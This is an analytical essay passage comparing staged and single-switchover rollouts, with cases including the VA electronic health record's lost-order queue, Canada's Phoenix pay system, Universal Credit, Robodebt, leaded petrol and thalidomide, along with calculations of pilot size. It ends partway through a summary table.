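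Patients in Spokane asked why nobody had scheduled their scans, and a radiology technician reported the problem four days after the system went live. The next day Cerner's support staff found more than 2,000 lost orders. By June 2021 more than 11,000 orders had gone to the queue, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Staff had to cancel and re-enter each order.

VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 of these cases and found that patients had come to harm in 149. They classed the harm as major in 2 cases, moderate in 52 and minor in 95. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist had ordered a follow-up in four weeks for a homeless veteran at risk of suicide, but nobody booked it. Six weeks after the first appointment, the patient called a crisis line and went into hospital. In a case classed as minor, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment. By then a doctor had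 diagnosed kidney disease caused by the diabetes, though it is unclear whether earlier treatment would have prevented it.

The figure of 149 is uncertain because the inspectors did not independently check the department's data, and the review covered only about one in nine lost orders. VA's deputy secretary objected that the radiology orders were never really unfulfilled, and asked for a comparison with orders lost under the old software, VistA. The inspectors refused because VistA warns doctors about an invalid order and won't let them sign it. That is a good reason to think VistA did not have this fault, but it does not show how many orders its users lost in other ways.

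### Design, disclosure and schedule

The software's design was mostly responsible for the lost orders. The deputy secretary blamed human error, such as data-entry mistakes, and Cerner and the modernisation office insisted that the queue was a feature of the software, not a bug. The inspectors agreed that it worked as intended but concluded that the design had harmed patients. Doctors are very likely to make mistakes when software offers them wrong options and then confirms their choice, and a longer timetable would not have removed those options.

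The same design did not have to cause the same harm at every hospital, though. A Cerner executive told the inspectors that every customer had the queue and that hospitals monitored it and worked through its orders. Customers had discussed problems with it on the company's help forum since at least 2014. Once Spokane's staff knew about the queue, they spent about 165 hours over six months monitoring and managing it, or a little over six hours a week. A hospital that knew about it from the first day could probably have prevented much of the harm with modest effort.

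The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about the queue before go-live. Cerner later claimed, with documentation, that a VA official had approved the queue's use in January 2020. The official and their supervisor both said they had not known about the queue, and the modernisation office could not produce the email that supposedly recorded the approval. Trainers could not have taught staff to watch a queue that VA didn't know existed, so for this fault the missing disclosure came before any failure of training. *Challenges in Deploying the Oracle Cerner* (2025) attributes the first phase's wider problems to inadequate testing, training, support and documentation, and predicts that continuing without fixing them would increase the risk to patients.

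The speed of the rollout from hospital to hospital cannot explain the 149 cases, because the review covered orders from the months when Spokane was the only site using the system. Switching the whole hospital over on a single date may have contributed. Staff had to retype existing radiology orders into the new system, and the 2,000 orders that disappeared in the first days were lost in that process.

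The timing of the rollout mattered more in 2022. Cerner did not remove the unmatched locations from the menu until September 2021, or add a warning for doctors until February 2022. The second hospital switched to the system a month later. In May a VA health official told Cerner that its fixes were inadequate, and two more sites switched in June. Later that month the head of the modernisation office told inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 that morning. The department had in effect used Spokane as a test site, then expanded before it knew that the repair worked.

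The inspectors made two recommendations. VA carried out one, to evaluate the queue and its repairs, by February 2023. The VA OIG lists the other, to examine why Cerner had failed to disclose the queue, as closed but not implemented.

### Faults that outlasted the early months

The queue was one of 60 safety concerns that a VA team found at Spokane. Between October 2020 and May 2022, the department received 1,134 reports of safety events linked to the new system from the first three sites to use it. The department's analysts attributed one catastrophic harm to the system, meaning death or major permanent loss of function.

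The new system also attached wrong drug identifiers to some prescriptions, and VA told its patient safety managers that automatic checks for allergies, duplicate orders and dangerous combinations were not working as expected. Oracle's April 2023 patch corrected new mail-order prescriptions, but The Hospitalist reports that wrong identifiers dating back to October 2020 stayed in VA's central database. Federal watchdogs warned that the medication records of nearly 250,000 patients might contain mistakes (Shane, 2024, *More pharmacy problems endanger future of VA's health records system*).

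Staff dissatisfaction seems to have lasted too long to be mainly a result of unfamiliarity. In a VA survey in September 2024, when most of the early hospitals had been using the system for two years or more, only 13% of respondents agreed that it made them as efficient as possible. Of 71 users whom GAO interviewed in 2023 and 2024, 58 said the system had increased risks to patients, according to Legis1, though the 71 were not a random sample and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to auditors.

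In February 2021, GAO advised VA to postpone further sites until it had closed all critical and high-severity findings from testing. GAO reported that the later hospitals had none, yet their complaints were serious enough for VA to halt the programme. Software can evidently pass its tests and still fail on a ward, so GAO also wants an independent operational assessment, in which outsiders test how well the system serves users in real working conditions. As of August 2026, VA had no plans for one.

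### Thirteen hospitals in six months

VA used the pause to change the product as well as the rollout. It had made more than 1,500 changes to the system's configuration by early 2025, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Electronic Health Record Modernization*, a repost of a GAO summary. It also gave hospitals less freedom to customise the software. The department's secretary, Doug Collins, credits the smoother rollout partly to standardising about 90% of the product across hospitals, according to Will (2026), in *Here's how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify*. Standardisation probably made the new pace possible, since a team that has set up one hospital can reuse most of the work at the next. But any mistake in a shared setup will also reach every hospital that uses it. VA was also hiring 400 extra staff for the transition when the rollout restarted.

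Before the restart, officials and auditors disagreed about switching hospitals in groups. VA's Neil Evans told a congressional hearing covered by Healthcare Dive that grouping was more efficient and let hospitals share good practice. GAO's Carol Harris replied that testing four sites at once would take enormous resources and that handling problems at several of them was risky.

Staff at hospitals that already had the system were still reporting disappearing notes, wrong doses and patients wrongly marked as dead, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *VA staff cite Oracle Health EHR glitches as expansion nears*. Oracle's Seema Verma told Congress that system performance was strong, with no incidents more than 95% of the time in each of the previous 21 months, The Spokesman-Review reported. Both accounts can be true, because a system can run without outages and still show a doctor the wrong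 dose.

GAO's November 2026 testimony, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, gives the first results. VA officials told the auditors that the four Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their performance targets, which they took to mean veterans were getting about the same service as before. VA had not finished its survey of users. EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026) adds that GAO had not assessed whether the performance measures were valid or the data reliable.

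The department had also not produced a master schedule covering all the work the programme requires. VA had not fully carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2020, down from 16 in December 2025 and 14 in August. But Harris lists several recommendations about preparation that were still open in August, including those for a strategy to get staff ready for the change and for evidence that better training had worked.

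Congress tried to keep the rollout in check with a funding bill that held back 30% of the year's $3.4 billion until July and made the money's release depend on a new cost estimate, a schedule for each site and proof that the rollout was meeting its goals (Nextgov/FCW, *VA readies to restart EHR deployments in 2026, despite lingering lawmaker unease*, 2025). By July, eight of the 13 sites had already switched. In August the department raised the ceiling on Oracle's contract from $10 billion to $27 billion. Contract documents quoted in Will's *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* (2026) attribute the increase to unexpected complexity, extensive customisation for individual sites and, in part, the accelerated schedule.

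In November 2026 a former Oracle employee alleged that the company had laid her off for warning supervisors that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans (Oliverio, 2026, *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*). These are one person's claims and do not establish that any patient was harmed. If they are true, preparation for the second phase was weaker than the department's account suggests.

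### Better preparation, or too soon to tell?

On the evidence so far, the faster second phase seems to have gone better than the first. VA met its target of 13 sites without another halt, GAO confirmed that the department had switched multiple sites without critical or high-severity issues, and the Michigan hospitals are meeting their targets by the department's account. Collins said that the last two sites of the year, Anchorage and Cleveland, "had no problems at all". The best-documented harm happened while only one hospital was using the system. This supports the view that preparation matters more than pace.

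However, the software, the setup, the amount of support and the department's experience changed between the phases along with the speed, so the comparison cannot show what the faster pace did by itself. Good preparation could be hiding problems caused by going fast. People who favour slow adoption can also cite this case, because the preparation took time. Five and a half years passed between Spokane's switch and Michigan's, and VA was not adding hospitals for most of that period. Perhaps the department could move fast in 2026 only because it had stopped in 2023.

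The evidence from Michigan is also early. VA began reviewing harm from the unknown queue eight months after Spokane's go-live, and the inspectors used a count from 16 months after it. On the same timetable, a hidden fault in Michigan would come under review in December 2026 and produce a count in August 2027, well into a year in which VA plans to switch 26 more sites. Oracle did not patch the drug identifier fault until two and a half years after it began.

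Official reassurance deserves little weight in the meantime. In April 2022 the head of the modernisation office told Congress there was no evidence that the system had harmed any patient, even though VA staff had sent details of the harm to that same official four months earlier. Independent scrutiny may also be weaker now, because President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general, Michael Missal, along with 16 others in January 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump ousts VA watchdog who flagged EHR safety risks*.

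The first phase is good evidence that a slow rollout does not protect patients from an undisclosed fault. It is too early to conclude from the second phase that a fast rollout is safe. About 150 of VA's 170 medical centres still use VistA, so researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare changes in deaths, delayed orders and staff workload at hospitals that have switched with changes at those that have not. They would need to know how VA chose which hospitals went first.

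VA does not plan to wait for such a study. Its next four sites, in Wisconsin and Michigan, are due to switch in January 2027, and it wants to finish by November 2031. It plans to switch 26 sites in 2027, which would leave about 125 for the last four years, or roughly 31 a year. VA has kept up its new pace for six months and would have to match or slightly exceed it for five more years. Collins does not see going back as possible, saying in November, "I don't have an option."

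## Did staged rollouts turn out better than single switchovers?

A staged rollout should prevent what happened after Spokane, when the Department of Veterans Affairs expanded its rollout before it knew whether its repairs worked. The organisation starts with a pilot, in which a small group uses the new system in real conditions, then adds larger groups one at a time. Before the pilot, managers choose what to measure, such as the share of people paid the wrong amount, and the level at which they will stop the rollout. After each group, they leave time to find faults, fix them and check that the fixes work.

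Managers need to decide before a pilot what result will stop the rollout, because people who have spent years on a project will be tempted to call a poor result acceptable. For example, a rule might halt a payroll system's rollout if more than five of the pilot's 500 paycheques are wrong. If the system gets 2% of paycheques wrong, the rule will halt it about 93% of the time. If it gets 0.5% wrong, the rule will halt it about 4% of the time. A stricter rule would stop more bad systems but also hold up more good ones.

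### How large a pilot has to be

Suppose a harm strikes each user independently with probability p. One user escapes it with probability 1 − p, and all n users in a pilot escape it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the pilot produces at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Rate of harm | Pilot of 24 | Pilot of 500 | Pilot of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
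| 1 in 100 | 21% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 26% |

As a rule of thumb, a pilot needs about 3 ÷ p users to have a 95% chance of producing one case.

The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much harm staging can prevent. Suppose 100,000 people will move to a system that quickly harms 1 in 1,000 of them. A single switchover harms about 100 people. Suppose instead that the organisation moves 500 people, then 3,000, then 20,000, then the rest, and stops as soon as any group has a case. The first 500 people have 0.5 cases on average. There is a 61% chance that they have none, in which case the next 3,000 people have 3 cases on average. There is a 3% chance that both groups have none, in which case the next 20,000 people have about 20. The average total is 0.5 + 0.61 × 3 + 0.03 × 20, or about 3 people harmed instead of 100.

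Real pilots do worse than this, partly because someone has to notice each case and report it. If managers hear of only one case in five, the chance that a pilot of 3,000 reveals a 1-in-1,000 harm falls from 95% to 45%. Many harms also happen under the old system, so a single case doesn't show that the new system caused the harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 6%, researchers would need about 8,000 people on each system.

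The pilot group also has to resemble the people who come later. If a fault affects only couples with children, a pilot of single people won't reveal it, however large the pilot is. A larger pilot also won't help if it lasts six months and the harm takes three years to appear. To catch slow harms, an organisation has to wait longer between groups or keep monitoring the early users while it expands.

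### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 federal employees. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), 34 departments and agencies switched to the new system, Phoenix, on 24 February 2016, and the other 67 followed on 21 April. The Canadian Press (2025) nonetheless describes the launch as a "big bang" that moved everyone at once. Although there were two stages, nobody made the later departments wait for proof that employees in the earlier ones were being paid correctly.

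The trouble started with a budget shortfall. The government had approved $155 million (all Phoenix figures are in Canadian dollars) to build and introduce the software, but in 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated that this would cost $274 million. The executives running the project removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive pay, and assigned fewer staff rather than ask for more money. They also cut the planned gap between the two groups of departments' switchovers from seven months to two. They intended to add the missing functions only after all 101 organisations had switched.

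The executives had planned to pilot Phoenix with one department while the old system kept issuing real pay. In June 2015 they cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects, the kind of problem a pilot is meant to find, and because they could not reschedule it without delaying the launch.

A small pilot would easily have detected the faults. The auditors later calculated that 30% of employees had an error in the pay issued on 6 April 2016, two weeks before the other 67 organisations switched. At that rate, a pilot of 20 people would have had a 99.9% chance of showing at least one error. Some of those errors probably had other causes, because the government was also moving pay staff into one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, where requests were already piling up. But the executives already knew about many of the defects.

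The executives also knew the centre was short of capacity. The plan assumed that each pay adviser would handle 200 employees' files before Phoenix and 400 afterwards. By July 2015 the advisers, many of them new to the job, could handle about 150. The executives still doubled the centre's load to 184,000 files. At 150 files each, that would have taken about 1,230 advisers, but the centre had only 460.

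Two weeks before the launch, the consulting firm Gartner reported a critical risk that Phoenix would not pay people accurately and on time. It advised starting with a few departments whose pay was simple and running the old system alongside the new one. The Auditor General found that the executives did not consider this advice before the launch. The department's most senior official had no independent view of the project because all of that official's information came from the same executives. The executives commissioned one outside review, and its reviewers concluded that Phoenix was ready, but the executives had chosen whom they could interview.

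Stopping after February would have been hard even for managers who wanted to. In almost every scenario in the contingency plan, Phoenix kept running while staff fixed it, and the government's savings depended on eliminating about 1,200 pay advisers' jobs in the departments. With that much expertise gone, returning to the old arrangement was largely impractical.

More time would have allowed the pilot, and seven months between groups would have given managers longer to notice the errors. But the project had already taken seven years, and extra months would not have paid for the missing functions. The evidence suggests that poor implementation was the main problem, and that speed made it worse at the end, when the executives skipped the pilot to keep the launch date.

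By June 2017, overpayments and underpayments by Canada's Phoenix pay system totalled more than $520 million, and employees were waiting on 494,500 pay requests. The Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* reports that 233,653 transactions were still in the backlog in September 2025, two-thirds of them more than a year old. Senior official Alex Benay told the Canadian Press in 2025 that fixing the problems had probably cost taxpayers about $5.1 billion.

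The cost of Phoenix is still growing. The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)* puts the year's total at $937.5 million. Without the regular cost of running payroll, the total is about $770 million, eleven times the $70 million a year that the new arrangements were supposed to save. Neither figure includes damages paid to employees. Treasury Board, which employs federal staff, has recommended that the government stop publishing these costs, according to the Public Service Alliance of Canada's *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*.

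Canada is introducing Dayforce, the replacement for Phoenix, more carefully. According to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, three organisations will go first, and staff are calculating pay for the same employees and periods in both systems and comparing the results. Benay argued that paying to run two payrolls at once was better than another single switchover. In January 2026, however, the government shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid that expense. The Auditor General warned that the new schedule could bring back problems like those of 2016. A preliminary estimate puts the cost of the replacement at more than $4.2 billion, excluding important transition costs.

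### Universal Credit before and after its restart

Universal Credit, a British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, replaced six older benefits. Ministers planned to launch it nationally in October 2013 and move eight million households onto it by 2017. This plan also included pilots in four areas from April 2013, which left six months to learn from them before the launch.

The original plan for Universal Credit collapsed before the pilots began. Government reviewers found in February 2013 that the Department for Work and Pensions had no detailed blueprint or transition plan, according to the National Audit Office (2013), which audits British public spending. Timmins (2026) reports in *From disaster to completion*, a history of the programme, that the reviewers also thought the software was too insecure to put online. The government restarted the programme, cut the four planned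 pilots to one and limited that pilot to the simplest claims.

The department then ran two systems. It slowly extended the original software to more jobcentres, with staff doing by hand what the software could not do safely, while a new team built a replacement. In November 2014 the replacement went live for 24 people in Sutton, south London, with more than 100 staff watching. A group that small can reveal only common faults, as the table above shows. But the department kept adding people and types of claim, and after 15 months it accepted every type of new claim in Sutton. From May 2016 it added jobcentres elsewhere in batches of five, and it slowed this expansion three times over the next two years. The department took three years to reach the first quarter of the jobcentres and nine months to reach the rest.

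| | Phoenix | Universal Credit after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| First to use the new system | 34 departments and agencies | 24 people |
| Time until it covered all departments, or all new claims | 2 months | About 4 years |
| Response to warnings | Kept the launch date | Slowed the expansion three times |
| Who briefed senior officials and ministers | The project's own executives | A board that often had an independent chair |

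### What the stages caught and what they cost

The staged rollout of Universal Credit exposed several wrong assumptions while few claimants were on the system. The Department for Work and Pensions had expected 90% of claimants to prove their identity online, but only 38% managed it, according to the National Audit Office's *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018). In early 2017, only 55% of new claimants received their full first payment on time. The department raised that to 80% by the end of the year, when about a tenth of the eventual claimants were on the system. If it had met its original timetable, millions of households would have moved to Universal Credit before these improvements.

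When the pandemic hit, almost a million people claimed Universal Credit in a fortnight. The website slowed at times but never crashed, and the department says it paid about 93% on time. Timmins doubts that the old benefits could have coped. This counts in favour of the staged approach, but it also shows the value of finishing the rollout, since by then every jobcentre had been taking new claims on the system for over a year.

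Moving people off the old benefits was a separate job, and the department tested its method on 1,848 of them in 2022. A group that size had an 84% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people. The tests showed that people on tax credits, a payment for low earners and families, were less likely than others to respond. Yet the department planned for only 3% of households failing to claim. By December 2023, 31,500 households had not claimed and had lost their old payments, which was 21% of closed cases, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024).

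The department did not fully understand why so many people had not claimed. Some may have earned too much by then to qualify. The small number of complaints reassured the department, but this was weak evidence, because people who wrongly believe they are not entitled to money have no reason to complain about not getting it. The department changed its letters, added a second reminder, and raised its forecast of non-claimants among people receiving only tax credits to 26%.

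Staging was expensive. The department spent £837 million on the interim software, which it then shut down. The estimated cost of introducing Universal Credit reached £2.9 billion by 2023, £912 million more than in the 2018 plan, although the auditors attribute the increase to inflation and new anti-fraud measures as well as delays. The department closed two of the last old benefits in March 2026 and set 30 June for the final ones, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Abolition of Legacy Benefits* (2026). The June date is almost nine years after the original deadline.

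The delay also cost some claimants money. In 2022 the government postponed moving people on a sickness benefit to Universal Credit until 2028. This was meant to save about £1 billion, because as a group they would have received more on Universal Credit. The department estimated that 51% of them would have gained, by about £130 a month on average. They could switch voluntarily, but those who did so and ended up worse off would not have had their income protected. The government later brought the move forward.

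Universal Credit is a better test of staged rollouts than a comparison with Canada, because the same department tried to introduce the same benefit in two ways. The hurried version never got beyond simple cases, while the staged version now reaches more than 8 million people. But with the restart, the department also brought the software work in-house and, from 2014, kept one official in charge for a decade after going through five in about four years. Timmins credits these changes as well as the gradual expansion, and the history of one programme can't show how much each contributed.

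### Hardship that the stages revealed but did not remove

Universal Credit pays monthly in arrears, so new claimants originally waited six weeks for any money, and many had no savings. In 2017 the department paid about 113,000 new claims late, by four weeks on average. In a survey the department published in 2018, four in ten claimants on the new software reported financial difficulties. That figure comes without a comparison to people on the old benefits, many of whom also struggled. But the National Audit Office found that rent arrears owed to councils and landlords rose after the new service arrived, and that food bank use rose in at least some areas.

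The staggered dates let researchers compare people in similar circumstances who came under Universal Credit at different times depending on where they lived. Wickham, Bentley and colleagues (2020), in *Effects on mental health of a UK welfare reform, Universal Credit*, used a national survey that followed about 52,000 people of working age from 2009 to 2018. Their difference-in-differences analysis compared the change among unemployed people after the benefit reached their area with the change among people who were not unemployed. Psychological distress rose by 6.6 percentage points more among the unemployed, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 11.4. The interval is wide, and the researchers identified people by employment and area rather than by whether they had claimed. But a general worsening of the economy or the benefit system could explain the result only if it had followed the rollout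 from area to area.

A slow rollout therefore did not protect claimants from harm. Some of the harm came from poor delivery, such as the late payments, and this lessened as the department gained experience. But even claimants paid on time had to wait six weeks because ministers wanted the benefit to resemble a monthly salary, a policy choice that software testing could not change.

In November 2017, complaints and parliamentary pressure led the government to cut the wait to five weeks, where it remains, and to double the maximum advance to a full month's benefit. An advance is a loan, so it moves some of the hardship into later months.

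The department was also slow to accept what the stages showed. It argued that because advances were available, claimants should not suffer hardship, and in 2018 the auditors found that it had no systematic way to gather evidence of hardship from councils and charities. From that year it met such groups monthly to plan the move from the old benefits, and even fierce critics of Universal Credit told Timmins that the meetings helped.

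### When a pilot succeeds and the expansion fails

A pilot can also look better than the full rollout because the people running it choose easy sites and give them extra help. The department's early evaluations found that Universal Credit claimants were 4 percentage points more likely than people on the old unemployment benefit to find work within six months. The National Audit Office doubted that this gain would last, because the early offices had simple cases and spent more on each one. A later evaluation of single claimants, using data from 2018, found a gain of 2 points. Single parents gained 5 points, so the effect may not have shrunk for every group.

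The evidence from Kenya is much better, because researchers randomised who ran the programme. Earlier charity-led trials in western Kenya had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short-term contracts. The government then decided to hire 18,000 such teachers across the country. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues built a trial of 192 schools into that expansion (*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, 2018). Some schools got a contract teacher through an international charity, some got one through the government on an identical contract, and the rest got none.

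Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and not at all in the government's. Differences between the teachers each hired explained little of the gap. Bold and colleagues attribute it mainly to political and bureaucratic opposition, which delayed the government's programme and led people to interpret the same contract differently. The teachers' union fought the scheme, and teachers who expected the government to make them permanent had less reason to fear being fired for poor work.

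The earlier trials were right about contract teachers supervised by a charity, but they could not reveal the union's resistance, because a charity's programme in one part of the country gave a national union little to resist. A larger pilot run by the same charity would not have revealed it either, whatever pilot size the formula gives. The government would have learned more from a modest trial run by its own officials on the budget they would have later. It ran such a trial in its half of the 2018 study's teacher-hiring schools, but by then it was already hiring nationwide.

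## When was the technology itself at fault, and when did delay do the damage?

Kenya's contract teachers helped pupils when a charity ran the scheme, so poor delivery was a fair explanation when the government's version failed. Leaded petrol was itself at fault. It harmed people wherever drivers burned it, and no training or testing by sellers or drivers would have made it safe.

### Leaded petrol

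Fuel companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1922 to stop fuel igniting at the wrong moment in the engine. People breathed in lead from the exhaust, and it settled in dust and soil, which small children get on their hands and swallow. The review *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* explains that children absorb four to five times as much environmental lead as adults. The body stores lead in the skeleton, and the damage is permanent.

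The first warning about leaded gasoline came almost immediately. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* describes a cluster of poisonings in the 1920s among workers who handled the additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. Among the affected workers, 80% had convulsions and five died. Producers paused briefly and then resumed.

Safer handling might have protected the refinery workers, but it could not have protected children who lived beside busy roads. Their exposure was much lower, and for decades nobody could see what it did. According to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*, children usually show obvious symptoms only above about 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and US health officials in the 1970s set their threshold for concern at that level. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that, among children without symptoms,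 those with more lead in their teeth did worse on IQ and language tests and behaved worse at school. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence of IQ loss at fairly low exposure to that year, 57 years after leaded petrol went on sale.

A more careful introduction, with less lead in each litre of fuel, would probably have prevented little of the harm. The aviation review cites a study in which children's IQ fell by 7.4 points as blood lead rose from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, but by only another 2.5 points between 10 and 30. On these figures, cutting a child's blood lead from 30 to 10 would have reduced exposure by two-thirds but prevented only 2.5 of the 9.9 points of IQ loss. The children in such studies also differ in ways other than lead exposure, but researchers in several countries have found the same pattern.

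Use of leaded petrol peaked in the 1970s and 1980s, when virtually every country used it. The United States banned it for road vehicles in 1996, and China banned it in 2000. Governments agreed on a worldwide phase-out at a summit in South Africa in 2002, according to *Potential Health Risks of Lead Exposure from Early Life through Later Life*, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021.

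*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites a 2022 estimate by McFarland and colleagues that lead exposure took about 824 million IQ points from Americans alive in 2015. That averages about 2.6 points each across roughly 320 million people, a loss too small for an individual or family doctor to notice. If lead had spread more slowly, fewer children would have been exposed before 1979 and the total damage would have been smaller, but a given amount of lead would have hurt a child about as badly.

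### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as an over-the-counter sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. The drug can damage an embryo between about the 20th and 36th day after fertilisation. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, most often shortened or missing limbs, and many more probably died in the womb.

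In 1959 a gynaecologist warned Grünenthal, the maker of thalidomide, about deformed babies, according to a timeline by the Associated Press (2012). Two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently identified the drug as the cause in 1961. The link was easier to find because the malformations were so unusual. In Hamburg they affected 17 in every 10,000 newborns while other birth defects stayed at their usual rate, and most of the mothers had taken the drug early in pregnancy. By 1962 thalidomide was off the market in most of the world.

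The United States never approved thalidomide. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), an American company applied for a licence in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was worried by reports of nerve damage in patients and by what such a drug might do in pregnancy. The country had only 17 cases, according to the same source, and these arose because the FDA had allowed the drug in clinical trials (O&G Magazine, *Making headlines*). West Germany, which had no effective drug laws, had some 5,000 affected children, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Adjusted for population, that is nearly a thousand times the American rate. Because the drug was the same in both countries, the gap is very strong evidence that slow approval prevented harm.

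The thalidomide case is weaker evidence that every country should have been slow. Only 14 months passed between the American application and the first withdrawals. In that time Kelsey's best evidence came from patients abroad, and the proof about birth defects came from babies born in countries that had adopted the drug quickly. If every country had simply waited, that proof would not have existed, and a later launch could have done the same damage. Delay helps only if someone uses the time to find out what is wrong. Even then, the usual laboratory tests might have missed the danger, because mice are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys. Regulators began to require tests on several species after the disaster. Vargesson considers it unclear whether anyone could have prevented the disaster by the standards of the time.

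Doctors now prescribe thalidomide for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and for complications of leprosy, under programmes that check that patients are not pregnant. In Brazil some leprosy patients have shared their tablets with people who did not know the danger, and children have again been born with the same malformations. Before 1961 the drug itself was at fault, because a careful doctor had no reason to keep it from a pregnant woman. Since then, preventing harm has depended on implementation, specifically how well health services control who takes the drug.

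### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, harmed people through its rule for estimating income. Australia pays welfare benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. The government suspected that many people had under-reported their earnings, so it compared their reports with the annual totals that employers gave the tax office. If a person could not explain a difference, the software applied income averaging, which spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and treated the result as the person's real fortnightly income.

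Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She then stops work to study and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $300.

The employer's total is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight when averaged over 26 fortnights. The software calculates that each payment should have been 0.5 × ($1,000 − $300) = $350 lower, and it raises a debt of 13 × $350 = $4,550. A 10% penalty adds $455, although she owes nothing.

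Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to concede that the method was unlawful, had a similar pattern of work and study. The agency claimed just over $3,200 from her. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) recounts that the debt came to $1.48 after the agency asked her employers what they had actually paid her. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. An analysis of government data on Austaxpolicy found that at most 10% of benefit recipients with earnings had a stable income over a year. The share was under 3% for young people on benefits.

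A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces its overview. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

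Whiteford argues that the policy itself caused the fiasco and that implementation had little to do with it. That is mostly right, because flawless software and well-trained staff would still have charged the woman in the example $4,550. But implementation determined how many people the rule reached. Compliance officers had previously checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and, where necessary, asked employers for details. The new scheme was meant to carry out 866,857 reviews and required recipients to find their own payslips, sometimes from five years earlier. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. At that rate, some 520,000 of the planned reviews would have ended in averaging by default.

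The commission also found that the agency had rushed the rollout. In September 2016 it went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, without properly evaluating its pilots. The website sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted it twice. By late January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

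A slower rollout would have reduced those numbers, but it might not have ended the scheme any sooner. By January 2017 newspapers were full of reports of false debts, and the commission concluded that ministers should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. They kept it going until November 2019. In April 2017 the ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, accepted that the system followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled the ombudsman's investigation and that another misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people whose cases it examined.

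The Australian government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.75 billion in debts. By June 2026, Robodebt had cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

### What slow adoption cost

Unleaded petrol was a beneficial technology that spread slowly, and researchers in Shanghai measured part of the harm from the delay. Between 1988 and 1996 they showed that leaded petrol was the main source of lead in the city's children. The phase-out began in 1997. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that within a year, the share of children with blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre, the level at which the World Health Organization recommended action, fell from 57.8% to 25.7%. By 2006 it was 5.8%.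 If an earlier phase-out would have had the same first-year effect, each year of delay kept about 32 in every 100 children above that level unnecessarily. The researchers had no comparison city, and other sources of lead may have declined too, but a gradual decline would rarely cut the share by more than half in a year.

The clearest estimate of lives lost to delay comes from Covid-19 vaccines. In 2022 epidemiologists at Imperial College London fitted a model of the disease's spread to deaths in 185 countries and territories during the first year of vaccination, then reran it without vaccines and with more people vaccinated in poor countries. Using excess deaths (deaths above the normal number), they estimated that vaccines prevented about 19.8 million deaths. If every low-income country had met the target of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021, vaccines would have prevented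 45% more deaths in those countries. With 40% vaccinated, they would have prevented more than twice as many.

These figures are less certain for the poorest countries, where many deaths go unregistered and excess deaths have to be estimated. The model also relies on assumptions about how people would have behaved without vaccines. But the delay almost certainly did a lot of harm. It had little to do with caution, because large trials had already tested the vaccines and low-income countries were mostly waiting for doses.

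### Features that sort the cases

| Case | Time until the harm was clear | Could careful use prevent it? | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 57 years, for children without symptoms | No | No |
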